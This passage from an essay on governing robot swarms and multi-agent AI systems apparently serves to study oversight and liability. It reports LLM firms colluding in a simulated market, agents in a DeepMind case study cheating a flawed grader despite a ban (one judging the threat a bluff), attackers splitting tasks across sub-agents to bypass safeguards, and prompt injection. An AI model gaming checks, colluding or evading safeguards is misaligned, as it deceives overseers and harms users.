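The longer probation clearly helped in the simulations, but each setting had only ten runs. No new Byzantine robots arrived in the last 15 minutes, so part of the recovery from 80% happened while the attack was suspended. The tests with physical robots had only one run in each of four configurations.

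Two of the failures would matter outside the laboratory. First, the robots treated three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but normal robots' estimates also become nearly identical as they approach the right answer, so the swarm removed some normal robots. Second, only the original 12 robots could add blocks to the record. When Byzantine newcomers got the vote early and expelled too many of the originals, block production could stall, and without new blocks the swarm could no longer vote to remove anyone.

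### When the robots learn

The robots in these experiments gathered more data over time, but their programs stayed the same. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), each robot trained a model and sent it to the swarm, which merged the models into a shared one. (Federated learning is a training method and does not imply a federated regime.) Byzantine robots that sent good models at first earned more tokens than the normal robots, especially when there were at least three Byzantine robots. They could then use the tokens to manipulate the shared model.

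A good record is weak evidence about a normal robot too, if it has changed since. A robot might pass its probation with one version of its software and vote with another. The contract, like the drones' index, would not register the update.

Filters can also hold back improvement. Suppose dust on the sensors makes every robot report 12% white tiles when the truth is 25%. One robot learns to correct for the dust and reports 25%. Under a ten-point limit, the contract would reject the only correct estimate and charge the robot 40 tokens. W-MSR would discard the estimate too. Winfield and colleagues describe swarm robots as typically alike, which leaves room for common-cause failures like this one. They also write that a swarm has no common-mode failure point because its control is decentralised, but that is true of the control links, not of the sensors in this example.

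### Who may join, and under how many names

An attacker can enter one machine in a swarm under several names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. By Lamport's limit, 12 normal robots can tolerate five Byzantine members but not six, so a single computer posing as six robots could prevent agreement. Strobel and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the membership. Zakir and colleagues slow an attacker down by limiting how quickly newcomers arrive and making them wait to vote, but neither measure establishes that two names belong to two machines.

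A manufacturer or public registry could issue one certificate per robot. This would give one body control over admission, even if the swarm decided everything else itself. Strobel and colleagues also suggest that existing members could vouch for newcomers, or that the robots' owners could grant permission.

When the robots in a swarm belong to competing owners, the swarm also needs rules for removing robots. In Zakir and colleagues' system, an expelled robot's tokens go to the robots that voted it out. If tokens decided which robots could use a charging station, a company would have a reason to program its robots to accuse a rival's robots.

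### Who can change the rule

With W-MSR, the number of values to discard is part of each robot's program, so changing it means updating every robot. A smart contract is easier to change because users can deploy a new one without reprogramming each machine. But the robots still have to receive the new contract, and any that are out of contact will keep using the old rule.

Zakir and colleagues' robots could vote on membership but not on the voting rules. The researchers set the required majority, the length of a vote and the probation period in advance. For future systems, they propose that committees of human stakeholders set such rules and the robots make routine decisions within them. A change to the rules could require a larger majority and take effect only after a delay, so that people have time to reject a malicious one. The delay would also hold up urgent fixes to the rules, so the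 committees would need a way to pause the swarm in the meantime.

### Stopping a swarm that is out of contact

In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) proposed questions to ask routinely before a swarm goes into use. One is whether users can interact with the swarm to prevent unwanted behaviour. Winfield and colleagues likewise consider it essential that humans oversee swarms and intervene if necessary.

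An operator who can reach only one robot has to rely on the robots to relay a stop command to each other. The command needs a signature so that a Byzantine robot cannot forge it, but such a robot can still fail to forward it. In Strobel and colleagues' sparsest trials, with eight robots in an arena 1.9 metres square, each robot was disconnected from all the others most of the time, so a stop command would have spread only when robots happened to meet. If the command also had to go through the blockchain, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would cover at least 22 metres in the 15 seconds before the next block.

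The robots could instead carry a permission that expires. Each one would work only while it held a recent signed message from the operator, and would otherwise stop or land in a safe place. The robots would stop even if the operator couldn't reach them, but the duration is hard to choose. With a ten-minute permission, a robot moving at one metre a second can travel 600 metres after the operator has decided to stop it. With a ten-second permission, the robots in those sparse trials would have stood still much of the time. Whoever holds the signing key would also have central control over a supposedly decentralised network, because they could stop the whole swarm by not sending new messages.

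Any such scheme gives up some of what makes a swarm useful. A swarm that keeps working when parts of it fail or lose contact will also keep working when its operator wants it to stop. That tradeoff may be acceptable underwater, where radio hardly works and a central controller would often be unreachable, but it is a poor one in a warehouse, where a reliable stop signal is easy to provide and a forklift needs decisions in less than 15 seconds.

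### Who answers for a swarm's harm

The blockchain makes it easier to investigate an accident. Every robot holds the same record, so investigators need to recover only one machine, and no owner can plausibly deny that their robot sent a particular message. But the record does not show whether a false reading came from a broken sensor, a bad update or sabotage. It also covers only what the robots sent to the contract, which may not include their movements.

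An operator may not have had much control either. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in emergency work, examines how to allocate responsibility when people supervise a swarm through combined displays rather than directing individual robots. It finds that the most pressing problems, such as gaps in responsibility, arise where one level of the system meets another.

Suppose robots from three farms share a track, and each follows a rule to stay half a metre from its neighbours. Together they block a gate, and an ambulance cannot reach an injured person. No robot has malfunctioned or broken the rule. Winfield and colleagues therefore want designers to assess the risks of the whole swarm as well as those of each robot. The injured person could hold all three farms to account if they had adopted the rule together, but if the robots had voted for it among themselves, each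 farm could argue that nobody had chosen it.

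## Experiments that compare central and distributed coordination

The swarm experiments mainly varied how many robots were faulty. To find out whether a group does better with a central coordinator, researchers have to give the same tasks to groups that differ only in how they are organised. Much of this work uses software agents, which are much cheaper to test in large numbers than robots.

In these experiments, "centralised" means only that the group has an orchestrator, which is a form of control. The word has a broader meaning for a port or a robotaxi fleet. Governance hardly varies in the experiments, because the researchers own every agent and set all the rules. Two other experiments come closer to studying governance. One changed how rules were enforced in a simulated market, and the other recorded how agents behaved under a rule that nobody enforced.

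### Groups of software agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised group, an orchestrator divides the task among the other agents and checks what they send back. In a decentralised group, all the agents debate one another until they agree. A hybrid group has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

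The researchers tested these five arrangements on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the sets and eight on the other two, for a total of 260 combinations. Each arrangement had the same instructions, tools and limit on total reasoning, so a group could not do better simply by reasoning for longer.

The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the sets and how much better or worse the groups did, as a percentage of that rate. In financial analysis, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

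| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The sixth set consisted of command-line jobs. A single agent completed 34.4% of them. Independent groups did 1.7% better than the single agent, and centralised groups did 19.2% worse.

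Financial analysis suits a group of agents because its parts are separate. One agent can read regulatory news while a second searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Planning in Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks, is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised group, one agent handled the recipe, another handled the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. The messages between them used up budget that the single agent spent on the task.

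Across all six sets, centralised groups succeeded 46.3% of the time, decentralised groups 47.7% and single agents 46.6%. The choice between an orchestrator and a debate therefore mattered much less than whether the task could be divided.

The study's best-supported finding is that adding agents helps little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. Office tasks are a small exception. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a group will help, as the command-line jobs show. The study tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models probably pass 45% on more of these tasks alone. If the finding holds, groups will lose their advantage on those tasks, though people will also start to give agents harder ones.

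Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which arrangement would work best. Its predictions were correct for 87% of the combinations they had held back, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. It predicted the success rate poorly on a new kind of task. An engineer could use it to choose between arrangements for familiar work, but it would be a weak basis for deciding how to run a port.

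A port would also have agents from several makers. In a small test on web searches, the researchers mixed stronger and weaker models in 13 groups. Mixed centralised groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed decentralised groups scored 2 points higher. Centralised groups benefited more from strong agents under the orchestrator than from a strong orchestrator.

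### What "error amplification" measures

The study reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of wrong answers between groups and a single agent. A single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so a group that failed on every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

Kim and colleagues use two different measures. The simpler one compares failure rates. If *P* is the share of tasks completed, the failure rate is *E* = 1 − *P*, and the amplification is

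*E*(group) / *E*(single agent)

Independent groups completed 37.0% of the tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18. Centralised groups' failure rate is about 1.01 times that of single agents. The researchers give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which uses the text of the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Decentralised groups scored 7.8 and hybrid groups 5.1. The researchers applied each arrangement's average to every task set, so the figures do not show where the extra work arose. After the researchers controlled for other features of the groups, such as efficiency, the measure had no statistically significant effect on success. Oddly, independent groups score highest on it, although they had no coordination failures in the study's own classification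 of mistakes.

The counts of particular mistakes are easier to interpret. Agents in independent groups left out facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% in decentralised groups, where agents debated as equals, and 8.3% in centralised groups, which had an orchestrator. Debate achieved much of the reduction without a centre, so the comparison is better evidence for checking agents' work than for centralising coordination.

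### Adding more agents

More agents also need more coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for the number of reasoning turns that a group of *n* agents takes:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, three agents take about 24 turns and six take about 69, so doubling the group nearly triples the turns. With a fixed budget, each turn has to be shorter. The researchers conclude that agents have too little capacity left for their own reasoning once a group grows beyond three or four.

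That limit did not hold in every test. When they tried groups of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's older models, did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied groups that build applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens (pieces of text) in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups. Token use does not measure the quality of the result. The best size evidently depends on the task, the model and how the agents divide the work, so a rule such as "no more than four" would be premature.

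### Robot teams planned by language models

In *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) tested similar arrangements on teams of four to 32 simulated robots that moved or lifted boxes in a warehouse. Language models chose each robot's next action, the robots carried out these actions, and the models planned again.

The researchers compared four ways to plan:

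- One central model gave every robot its next action.
- Each robot had its own model, and the models took turns to speak until one of them announced a plan for all.
- The robots' models held the same kind of discussion, but a central model first gave them a draft plan.
- A central model made the plan, each robot's model checked its own part, and the central model revised the plan until all of them agreed.

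The last method had the highest success rate and needed the fewest actions. Discussion without a draft plan had the lowest success rate and used the most text, because the models often repeated one another or kept proposing the same action. A single central planner used the least text. It did almost as well as the best method with few robots but fell behind as the teams grew, partly because no other model caught its mistakes. A robot's own model could, for example, flag an assigned move that would cause a collision.

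The result for discussion is probably outdated. The researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, limited each prompt to 3,500 tokens, and counted a trial as a failure if the conversation grew too long for the model. *COHERENT* (2024) likewise attributes the poor performance of such discussions to prompts that grow with each robot and each round. Newer models can read far more text at once, which removes the hard limit, but the repetition in these discussions is still not useful.

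The set-up also favoured central planning. Every model had complete information about the warehouse and what each robot could do, and the central model was always available. Distributed control is most useful when a robot has information that the centre lacks or when the connection fails, and the experiment included neither condition.

Later work has made distributed planning more reliable by giving the language model less to do. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), central planners have consistently managed to arrange robots in formation. In early distributed versions, robots that were supposed to form a perimeter sometimes drifted towards the middle of the group. In a newer system, LLM-Flock, each drone's language model makes a plan, and a consensus procedure then adjusts that plan based on the plans of the drone's neighbours. LLM-Flock produced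 stable flocks with simulated and real drones. In the most successful systems, the language model writes a program or a set of coordinates once, and a fast conventional controller carries it out.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similar limit for software agents. The agents work well together when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They still struggle to treat each other as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy, as robots with different owners would have to do.

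### A simulated market with three kinds of rules

In a Cournot market, competing firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. The firms can earn more if they all hold back output, but each can earn even more by producing more while the others hold back.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared rules in such a market. Two firms, each run by a language model, made two products over many rounds. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, outputs and profits and kept notes on their plans. Earlier research had found that models in this position often divide the market without being told to, with each firm taking one product.

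The numbers from that earlier research show why this is profitable. Suppose each product sells for 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total output of that product. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If they compete in both products, the price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it 40, and produces 60 units, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

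The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's instructions banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program monitored the firms for signs of collusion and punished them according to a published schedule. Penalties started with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could end in suspension from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

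The schedule rests on a simple condition. If *p* is the probability that the program detects collusion and punishes it, *S* the loss to the firm when it does, and Δπ the gain from collusion, then punishment deters a firm that cares only about profit when

*pS* ≥ Δπ

In the example, the lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which is enough only if the program catches the firm at least 57% of the time. The middle fine, 1,350, is enough if the program catches the firm about 26% of the time.

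| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. It lowered the score of pairs running Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of pairs running GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so mixing models from different makers did not protect against collusion here.

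The penalties controlled collusion more than they prevented it. The program acted against firms in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, almost five per run. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round. A real regulator that had to fine companies this often might doubt its rules were working, even if customers were better off.

A more serious problem is that the score measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, and the program punishes firms partly for the same two things. Two firms could avoid both by each making 30 units of each product. The price would still be 70, but the score would be 0, which counts as "no evidence" of collusion. Total profits fell by about 16% compared with the market without rules, which suggests that the penalties did more than change who made what, although the fines may account for part of the drop.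 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to evade fixed thresholds.

The three regimes differed in more than their penalties. Firms in the third received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. A fourth group with the notices but no fines would have shown how much of the effect came from the fines.

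This design is useful for studying networks of machines because it separates control from governance. Each firm decided its own output in all three regimes, and only the outside authority changed. The authority's job was unusually easy because it could see every firm's output and immediately take that firm's profits. A port owner might have similar power over machines that must report their movements to it. Delivery robots with different owners may have no such overseer, and a fine imposed after a robot hits a pedestrian does little to help the injured person.

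### A rule against cheating that nobody enforced

In a Google DeepMind experiment without an enforcer, 100 agents tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents could send messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be rejected, but the only safeguard was the grading program, which had a flaw.

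The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The grader accepted this, the library published it, and other agents copied the method. Within half an hour, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Nine of the 100 agents ignored the rule, and another five refused to cheat at first but later did. One of these reasoned that the threat seemed to be a bluff, since others had cheated without consequence. The scoring added pressure to cheat, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted an answer first, so an honest agent lost its chance while it was still working. Another 24 agents objected, and the remaining 62 never noticed. The objectors checked the library, warned others, boycotted the task or filed complaints, although nobody had asked them to.

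The complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run. The objectors could see the fraud but could not remove a false proof or stop the test. There was a similar gap between noticing and stopping when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but in that case the company's own staff noticed.

The researchers argue that cutting the agents off from one another would have been the wrong remedy, because the library that spread the cheating also allowed other agents to detect it. That is plausible, but the experiment was a case study and did not compare groups with and without a library. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, but it is still unclear whether a monitored complaints address, a delay before publication or a better grader would have helped most. Together, the case study and the Cournot experiment are fairly good evidence that a written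 prohibition alone does not reliably restrain agents that have something to gain.

### Completed tasks and safe behaviour

Most of these experiments count completed tasks, which can conceal differences in safety. Chen and colleagues recorded a trial as failed if there was a collision, but also if the models talked for too long without agreeing. Two warehouse systems that each complete 95% of their jobs would get the same score, even if the failed jobs end with robots standing still in one system and crashing in the other.

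Checks also work differently when a group acts in the physical world. The orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' study could read a faulty answer and correct it before anyone used it. An orchestrator directing a crane would have to find the mistake before the crane moved, and slower checking would delay every load. Kim and colleagues list robots among the settings that still need testing.

A group can cause harm even if each member seems safe, as with the farm robots that blocked a gate. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes a gang of hackers that split an attack into parts and gave them to separate sub-agents to get past safeguards. The same division of labour nearly doubled the success rate in financial analysis. An agent that sees only its own part of a job may be unable to tell whether the job is harmful, so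 somebody who can see the whole request has to check it.

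## Proposals for agents with different owners

In most of the coordination experiments, the researchers owned every agent. Agents with different owners may have competing goals, and there may be nobody who can see or stop them all. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back with empty holds, while the other ten carry on and bring home a catch. If a tenth of the obedient captains stopped obeying after each such trip, fewer than half the fleet would turn back at the seventh warning.

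Bariach and Law argue that AI agents will soon be in a similar situation, but with no equivalent of a harbourmaster, fines or reputations. They call groups of agents "unruly swarms" when aligning each agent separately (making it act in line with human values) doesn't make the group's behaviour predictable. They still want companies to train safe agents, but want equal effort to go into the conditions under which agents interact.

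Four recent proposals deal with those conditions, and the container port is a useful test for them. The port's four firms know one another, but suppose an unfamiliar haulier from another city sends its own driverless truck to collect a container and leaves the booking to a software agent.

### Where one owner's reach ends

Gradient Institute sorts networks into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents can be relied on to share. The same agent can therefore be in different tiers depending on which agents it deals with. At the port, the scheduling agent is in the federated tier when it works with the cranes, because they share a common agreement. The owner of the haulier's agent has signed no agreement, so the scheduling agent's dealings with that agent take place in an open environment.

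Suppose an agent at a port starts booking the same crane for two trucks at once. If the port's landlord governs every agent, the landlord can read the agent's logs, restore its previous version and restart it. If the agent belongs to another firm under a port agreement, the landlord may be able to demand the logs and suspend the agent, but only the owner can repair it. If the agent belongs to an unknown haulier, the landlord can refuse its messages, but the haulier can try again under a new name.

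The likely failures change too. In the federated tier, Gradient Institute expects new failures to come from misaligned incentives. For instance, the truck maker would gain from software that reports its trucks as closer to the crane than they are. In open environments, failures appear across whole populations of agents. For example, a hundred hauliers might use the same model and all ask for the eight o'clock slot.

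For open environments, the study considers both a company that locks down what its agent may do and one that lets a general-purpose agent operate under several overlapping authorities. A port could reduce a booking to a form with a container number, a time and a truck's registration. The form would leave a malicious agent little room to do harm, but it would also keep an honest agent from explaining that its truck has a burst tyre. I would accept that loss at a port, because someone can explain the problem to a person by phone.

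The study leaves out failures in which a person or company breaks the agreed rules. This is a serious omission for the port, because one of the most likely ways for a federated agreement to fail is for a firm to skip the notice for an inconvenient update. The study also covers only agents built on language models and makes no policy recommendations.

### How an agent proves who sent it

A landlord that wants to refuse strangers needs to recognise them. The haulier's agent could prove its identity and its authority as follows:

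1. The haulier creates a pair of digital keys. The agent signs messages with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature.
2. A registry that the port trusts checks the haulier's company records. It then issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to this haulier's agent.
3. The haulier signs a mandate. It allows the agent to book the collection of one named container, today between 2 and 4 p.m., for at most €200.
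4. The port's scheduling agent sends the haulier's agent a random number. The agent signs it and returns it with the certificate and the mandate. An eavesdropper cannot reuse the answer later, because the next number will be different.
5. The scheduling agent checks the signatures and dates, and asks the registry whether it has cancelled the certificate. It also checks the shipping company's records to see whether this haulier may collect this container.
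6. The scheduling agent accepts the booking and stores the signed messages.

The check of the shipping records is easy to forget, and a similar omission exposed the owners of DJI's robot vacuums.

The booking agent may then pass part of the job to the truck by signing a second mandate. If M₁ is the set of actions that the haulier allowed, M₂ the set that the booking agent allowed, and so on down the chain, the last machine may do only what lies in

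M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ … ∩ M*ₙ*

Suppose the booking agent mistakenly authorises the truck to act until 5 p.m. and spend up to €150. The truck's authority still ends at 4 p.m., because the agent's own authority ends then, but the €150 limit applies. The port can trace the signatures from the truck back to the haulier.

That trail also helps establish who is bound by the deal. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a representative an "actor" and the person represented the "author". Baronchelli recalls in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that an agreement an actor makes within its authority binds the author. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* likewise calls for people to define and record agents' goals, so that delegated actions can still be traced to humans.

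A valid signature does not show that an agent is behaving as its owner wants. If the agent follows an instruction that someone has hidden in a document, it will sign the resulting request with its real key. The agent also keeps the same key after its behaviour changes.

The registry could put a digital fingerprint of the software into the certificate, so that any change to the software would invalidate the certificate. This works for a model that changes once a month, but an agent that stores a new memory after every job would need a new certificate each time. Leaving the memory out of the fingerprint avoids this problem but misses changes like the one in Shao and colleagues' coding agent, which became much less safe through its stored memories alone. A one-day certificate, renewed only after a short behavioural test, seems a reasonable compromise for a booking agent.

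### What today's protocols supply

Two open protocols already cover part of this exchange. El Financiero's *Los agentes inteligentes que pueden ayudarnos a ponernos de acuerdo* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents access to information, tools and services, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different organisations communicate and coordinate. The haulier's agent could contact the scheduling agent through A2A, and the scheduling agent could look up the container through MCP.

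No single AI company controls MCP or A2A. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, but it has been a project of the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025 (Goujon, 2026, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*). The Linux Foundation governs A2A.

Both protocols can use the web's ordinary methods of logging in and granting access, which helps with the checks at the gate. The port still has to decide which registry to trust, what a mandate may allow and who pays if the wrong container leaves. Similarly, agents from different countries and institutions would need further security, authorisation, governance and human supervision, according to El Financiero. A shared protocol also does not oblige anyone to cooperate. Some software suppliers admit only their own agents, and others charge outside agents for every operation.

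The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents. But in August 2026, Gradient Institute still listed agent identity standards as a gap, and said that other safeguards depend on them. A port that opened its gate to outside agents today would have to write many of the rules itself.

Goujon, an architect at IBM, proposes checking authority before every act. One component proposes the act, another decides whether policy allows it, and a third issues a token. A checkpoint lets the act go ahead only if the token is valid. This design ensures that every act that passes is authorised, provided that every route has a working checkpoint, the keys are safe, and the machine does exactly what the token describes.

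The last condition is much easier to meet for a bank transfer than for a crane. The command "Lower container 4471" can stay the same after an update that makes the crane lower it faster. Goujon also wants every autonomous act to be reversible, but dropping a container cannot be undone. He aims for agents to reach agreement within half a second in 95% of cases, and a truck at 30 km/h covers about four metres in that time. The model may suit bookings, but braking has to be handled outside it. The design also has no test results, and the preprint describing it has not been peer reviewed.

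### Machines that outlive their models

Morabito and Tatipamula address physical machines more directly. Their design includes identity, secure communication and a shared understanding of what messages mean. If a truck sends "clear" to mean that the road ahead is empty, a crane must not interpret it as "nobody is standing under the container".

The proposed design also runs each agent inside software that enforces a policy, known as a policy-governed runtime. Nvidia's OpenShell is roughly this kind of product. According to El Financiero, it gives an agent a secure place to run and manages the agent's credentials. The final element is observability, meaning that people can examine the agents' decisions and the data the agents exchange. The machine itself handles fast reactions, while distant servers handle strategy and learning.

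The harder problem is that machines outlast the models that run them. A crane that works for 25 years and receives a new model every four weeks will have about 325 versions. If each of the port's four firms has three versions in service at once, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations to test. A standard interface could reduce this to 12 tests, one for each version, as long as it covers everything the machines rely on. For example, the truck update that shortened arrival times by two seconds might pass a test of message formats and still disrupt the cranes' work.

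Morabito and Tatipamula fear that companies will commit to such interfaces too early. They call this "agentic ossification", by analogy with internet protocols, which become nearly impossible to replace once everyone uses them. QUIC, a method of sending data that Google developed, took years and considerable redesign to become a general internet standard. Agent protocols also come mostly from companies, and the machines that depend on them will be more expensive to replace than a web browser.

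Suppose the port's firms agree in 2027 on a message that contains a truck's position and speed but not its software version. In 2032 they want to add the version, but the crane maker no longer updates its oldest crane. Engineers usually leave room for new fields and let old machines ignore the ones they don't recognise. An old machine can safely ignore a truck's colour, but not a warning that its braking has changed. The standard therefore also needs mandatory fields, and a machine that doesn't recognise one must refuse to work with the sender. The old crane would then stop serving new trucks, which is safe but expensive.

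Waiting for a perfect standard also has drawbacks. Makers of connected household and industrial devices each built their own systems, a fragmentation that Morabito and Tatipamula describe as a business model. Certificates expired, the servers behind the devices changed, and owners abandoned products that still worked mechanically. The port could avoid some of this by standardising identity and the stop signal early, since neither depends much on how capable the models become. It could leave the language of negotiation open for longer. It should also get the right to renew a crane's certificate itself if the maker goes out of business.

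### Markets with limits

Even honest agents with valid certificates will compete to use the crane at eight in the morning. The port could let them bid for it. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss such markets in *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*, both from 2025. They call the emerging layer of trade between agents a "sandbox economy". Baronchelli reports their warning that, on the present course, this economy will arise by accident and spill over into the human economy. They propose building such markets deliberately, with controls including reputation and circuit breakers.

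A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. Suppose a slot at the crane costs €50 and two agents take turns to outbid each other by 10%, once a second. After *n* bids, the price is

50 × 1.1*ⁿ*

In the port's bidding war, the price passes €100 on the eighth bid and reaches about €15,000 after a minute, so a person who checks the screen every few minutes would not catch it in time. Similarly, in 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon set their prices based on each other's, and the price of a biology book reached $23.7 million. An automatic limit of €100 would end the port's bidding war within eight seconds.

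The port has to choose carefully what the breaker stops, because freezing the trucks would block the yard. Freezing new bids is harmless if trucks keep the slots they already have.

Reputation works more slowly. An agent that books slots and fails to turn up would get a worse record and later bookings. But its owner may be able to register a new agent with a clean record. If *V* is the future business that a good record brings, *c* the cost of a fresh identity and *g* the gain from cheating, then cheating pays whenever

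*g* > min(*V*, *c*)

even if the port catches every cheat. A record worth €5,000 deters very little if a new name costs €50. After the mass registrations on Moltbook, this is a realistic worry. Attaching the record to the haulier's company instead of its agent would raise *c* considerably.

A market can also be unfair in ways its users don't notice. Baronchelli describes a trial by Anthropic in December 2025 in which Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with a weaker model as the agent and for $65 with a stronger one. People with the weaker model got worse deals but gave them almost the same fairness ratings as the others did. At the port, a small haulier with a weaker model might overpay for years. Publishing each day's average price would at least let the haulier compare its own prices.

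To limit the financial damage, the port could give every haulier the same weekly allowance of tokens that have no value outside the market. A bidding war could then use up a haulier's tokens but not its money. A hospital's delivery could still arrive late because its haulier ran out of tokens, so no market for physical work can be entirely separate from the world outside.

### Whether a network can be responsible

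Suppose the haulier's agent moves its booking forward, the scheduling agent rearranges the cranes, a truck arrives early, and a container injures a dockworker, even though every machine followed its rules. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* points out that liability rules assume an actor, an action and a harm, so they fail when the cause is spread over thousands of interactions.

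One proposal is to treat the whole network as the actor. In an interview in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea of group agency, argues that companies and states can be agents in their own right. An agent must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd in a public square doesn't qualify, even if it moves in patterns that no individual planned.

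A centrally run port may well qualify, since its scheduling agent maintains a model of the yard, has the goal of moving containers and directs the machines. A distributed port, where trucks only give way to one another, has no shared model or goal, so it resembles the crowd. Group responsibility therefore fits centrally run ports better, even though injured workers need it more in distributed ports, where there is no obvious firm to sue.

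A group can show a pattern of behaviour without being an agent. In a naming game run by Baronchelli and colleagues, groups of language-model agents could develop a strong preference for one name even when no single agent showed it, so testing the agents one by one would have missed it. But a shared preference is not yet a goal that the group pursues, and it would be odd to hold the group responsible for it.

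List uses the company as his model for filling such "responsibility gaps". A court can hold a company liable and take its assets even when no employee is to blame. He is less sure how anyone would punish an AI system, and he doesn't claim that everything about companies applies to AI. In an earlier paper, List suggested that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers engineer them to function as moral agents or somebody else takes on the liability, or both.

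Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replied that the demand for moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. He also argued that transferring liability works only by applying rules about group responsibility that are justified independently, so AI needs no special rules.

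A blunter objection is that talk of responsible networks lets their owners avoid responsibility. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* argues that the law should make the right people liable, so that they have to solve the problem themselves. It reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents" for the attack on Hugging Face. Responsibility was fairly easy to assign in that case because OpenAI owned all the agents.

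Giving the port's network its own legal status could indeed make things worse. If its members set it up as a company with €2 million and an accident costs €5 million, the injured are left €3 million short, and the members lose only what they put in. It would be better for the landlord to compensate the dockworker first and then divide the cost among the members by a formula they accepted on joining. The landlord would need insurance, and the haulier would have to sign before its truck entered the port. The worker could then claim from a named firm, and nobody would have to decide whether the network is a moral agent. List allows this kind of liability transfer, and I think it answers most of the objection.

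Holding owners liable fails for agents that have none. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts agents that pay for their own computing and move between providers, so that no single person can switch them off. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, ran on the company's own machines throughout. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that stopping a rogue agent requires tracing the harm to the agent, finding the hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and having a means of forcing a shutdown. Any of these steps could fail if the agent runs in a country that won't help. The port can admit only agents with a liable firm behind them, but a website open to anyone can't screen agents this way.

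### One authority or several

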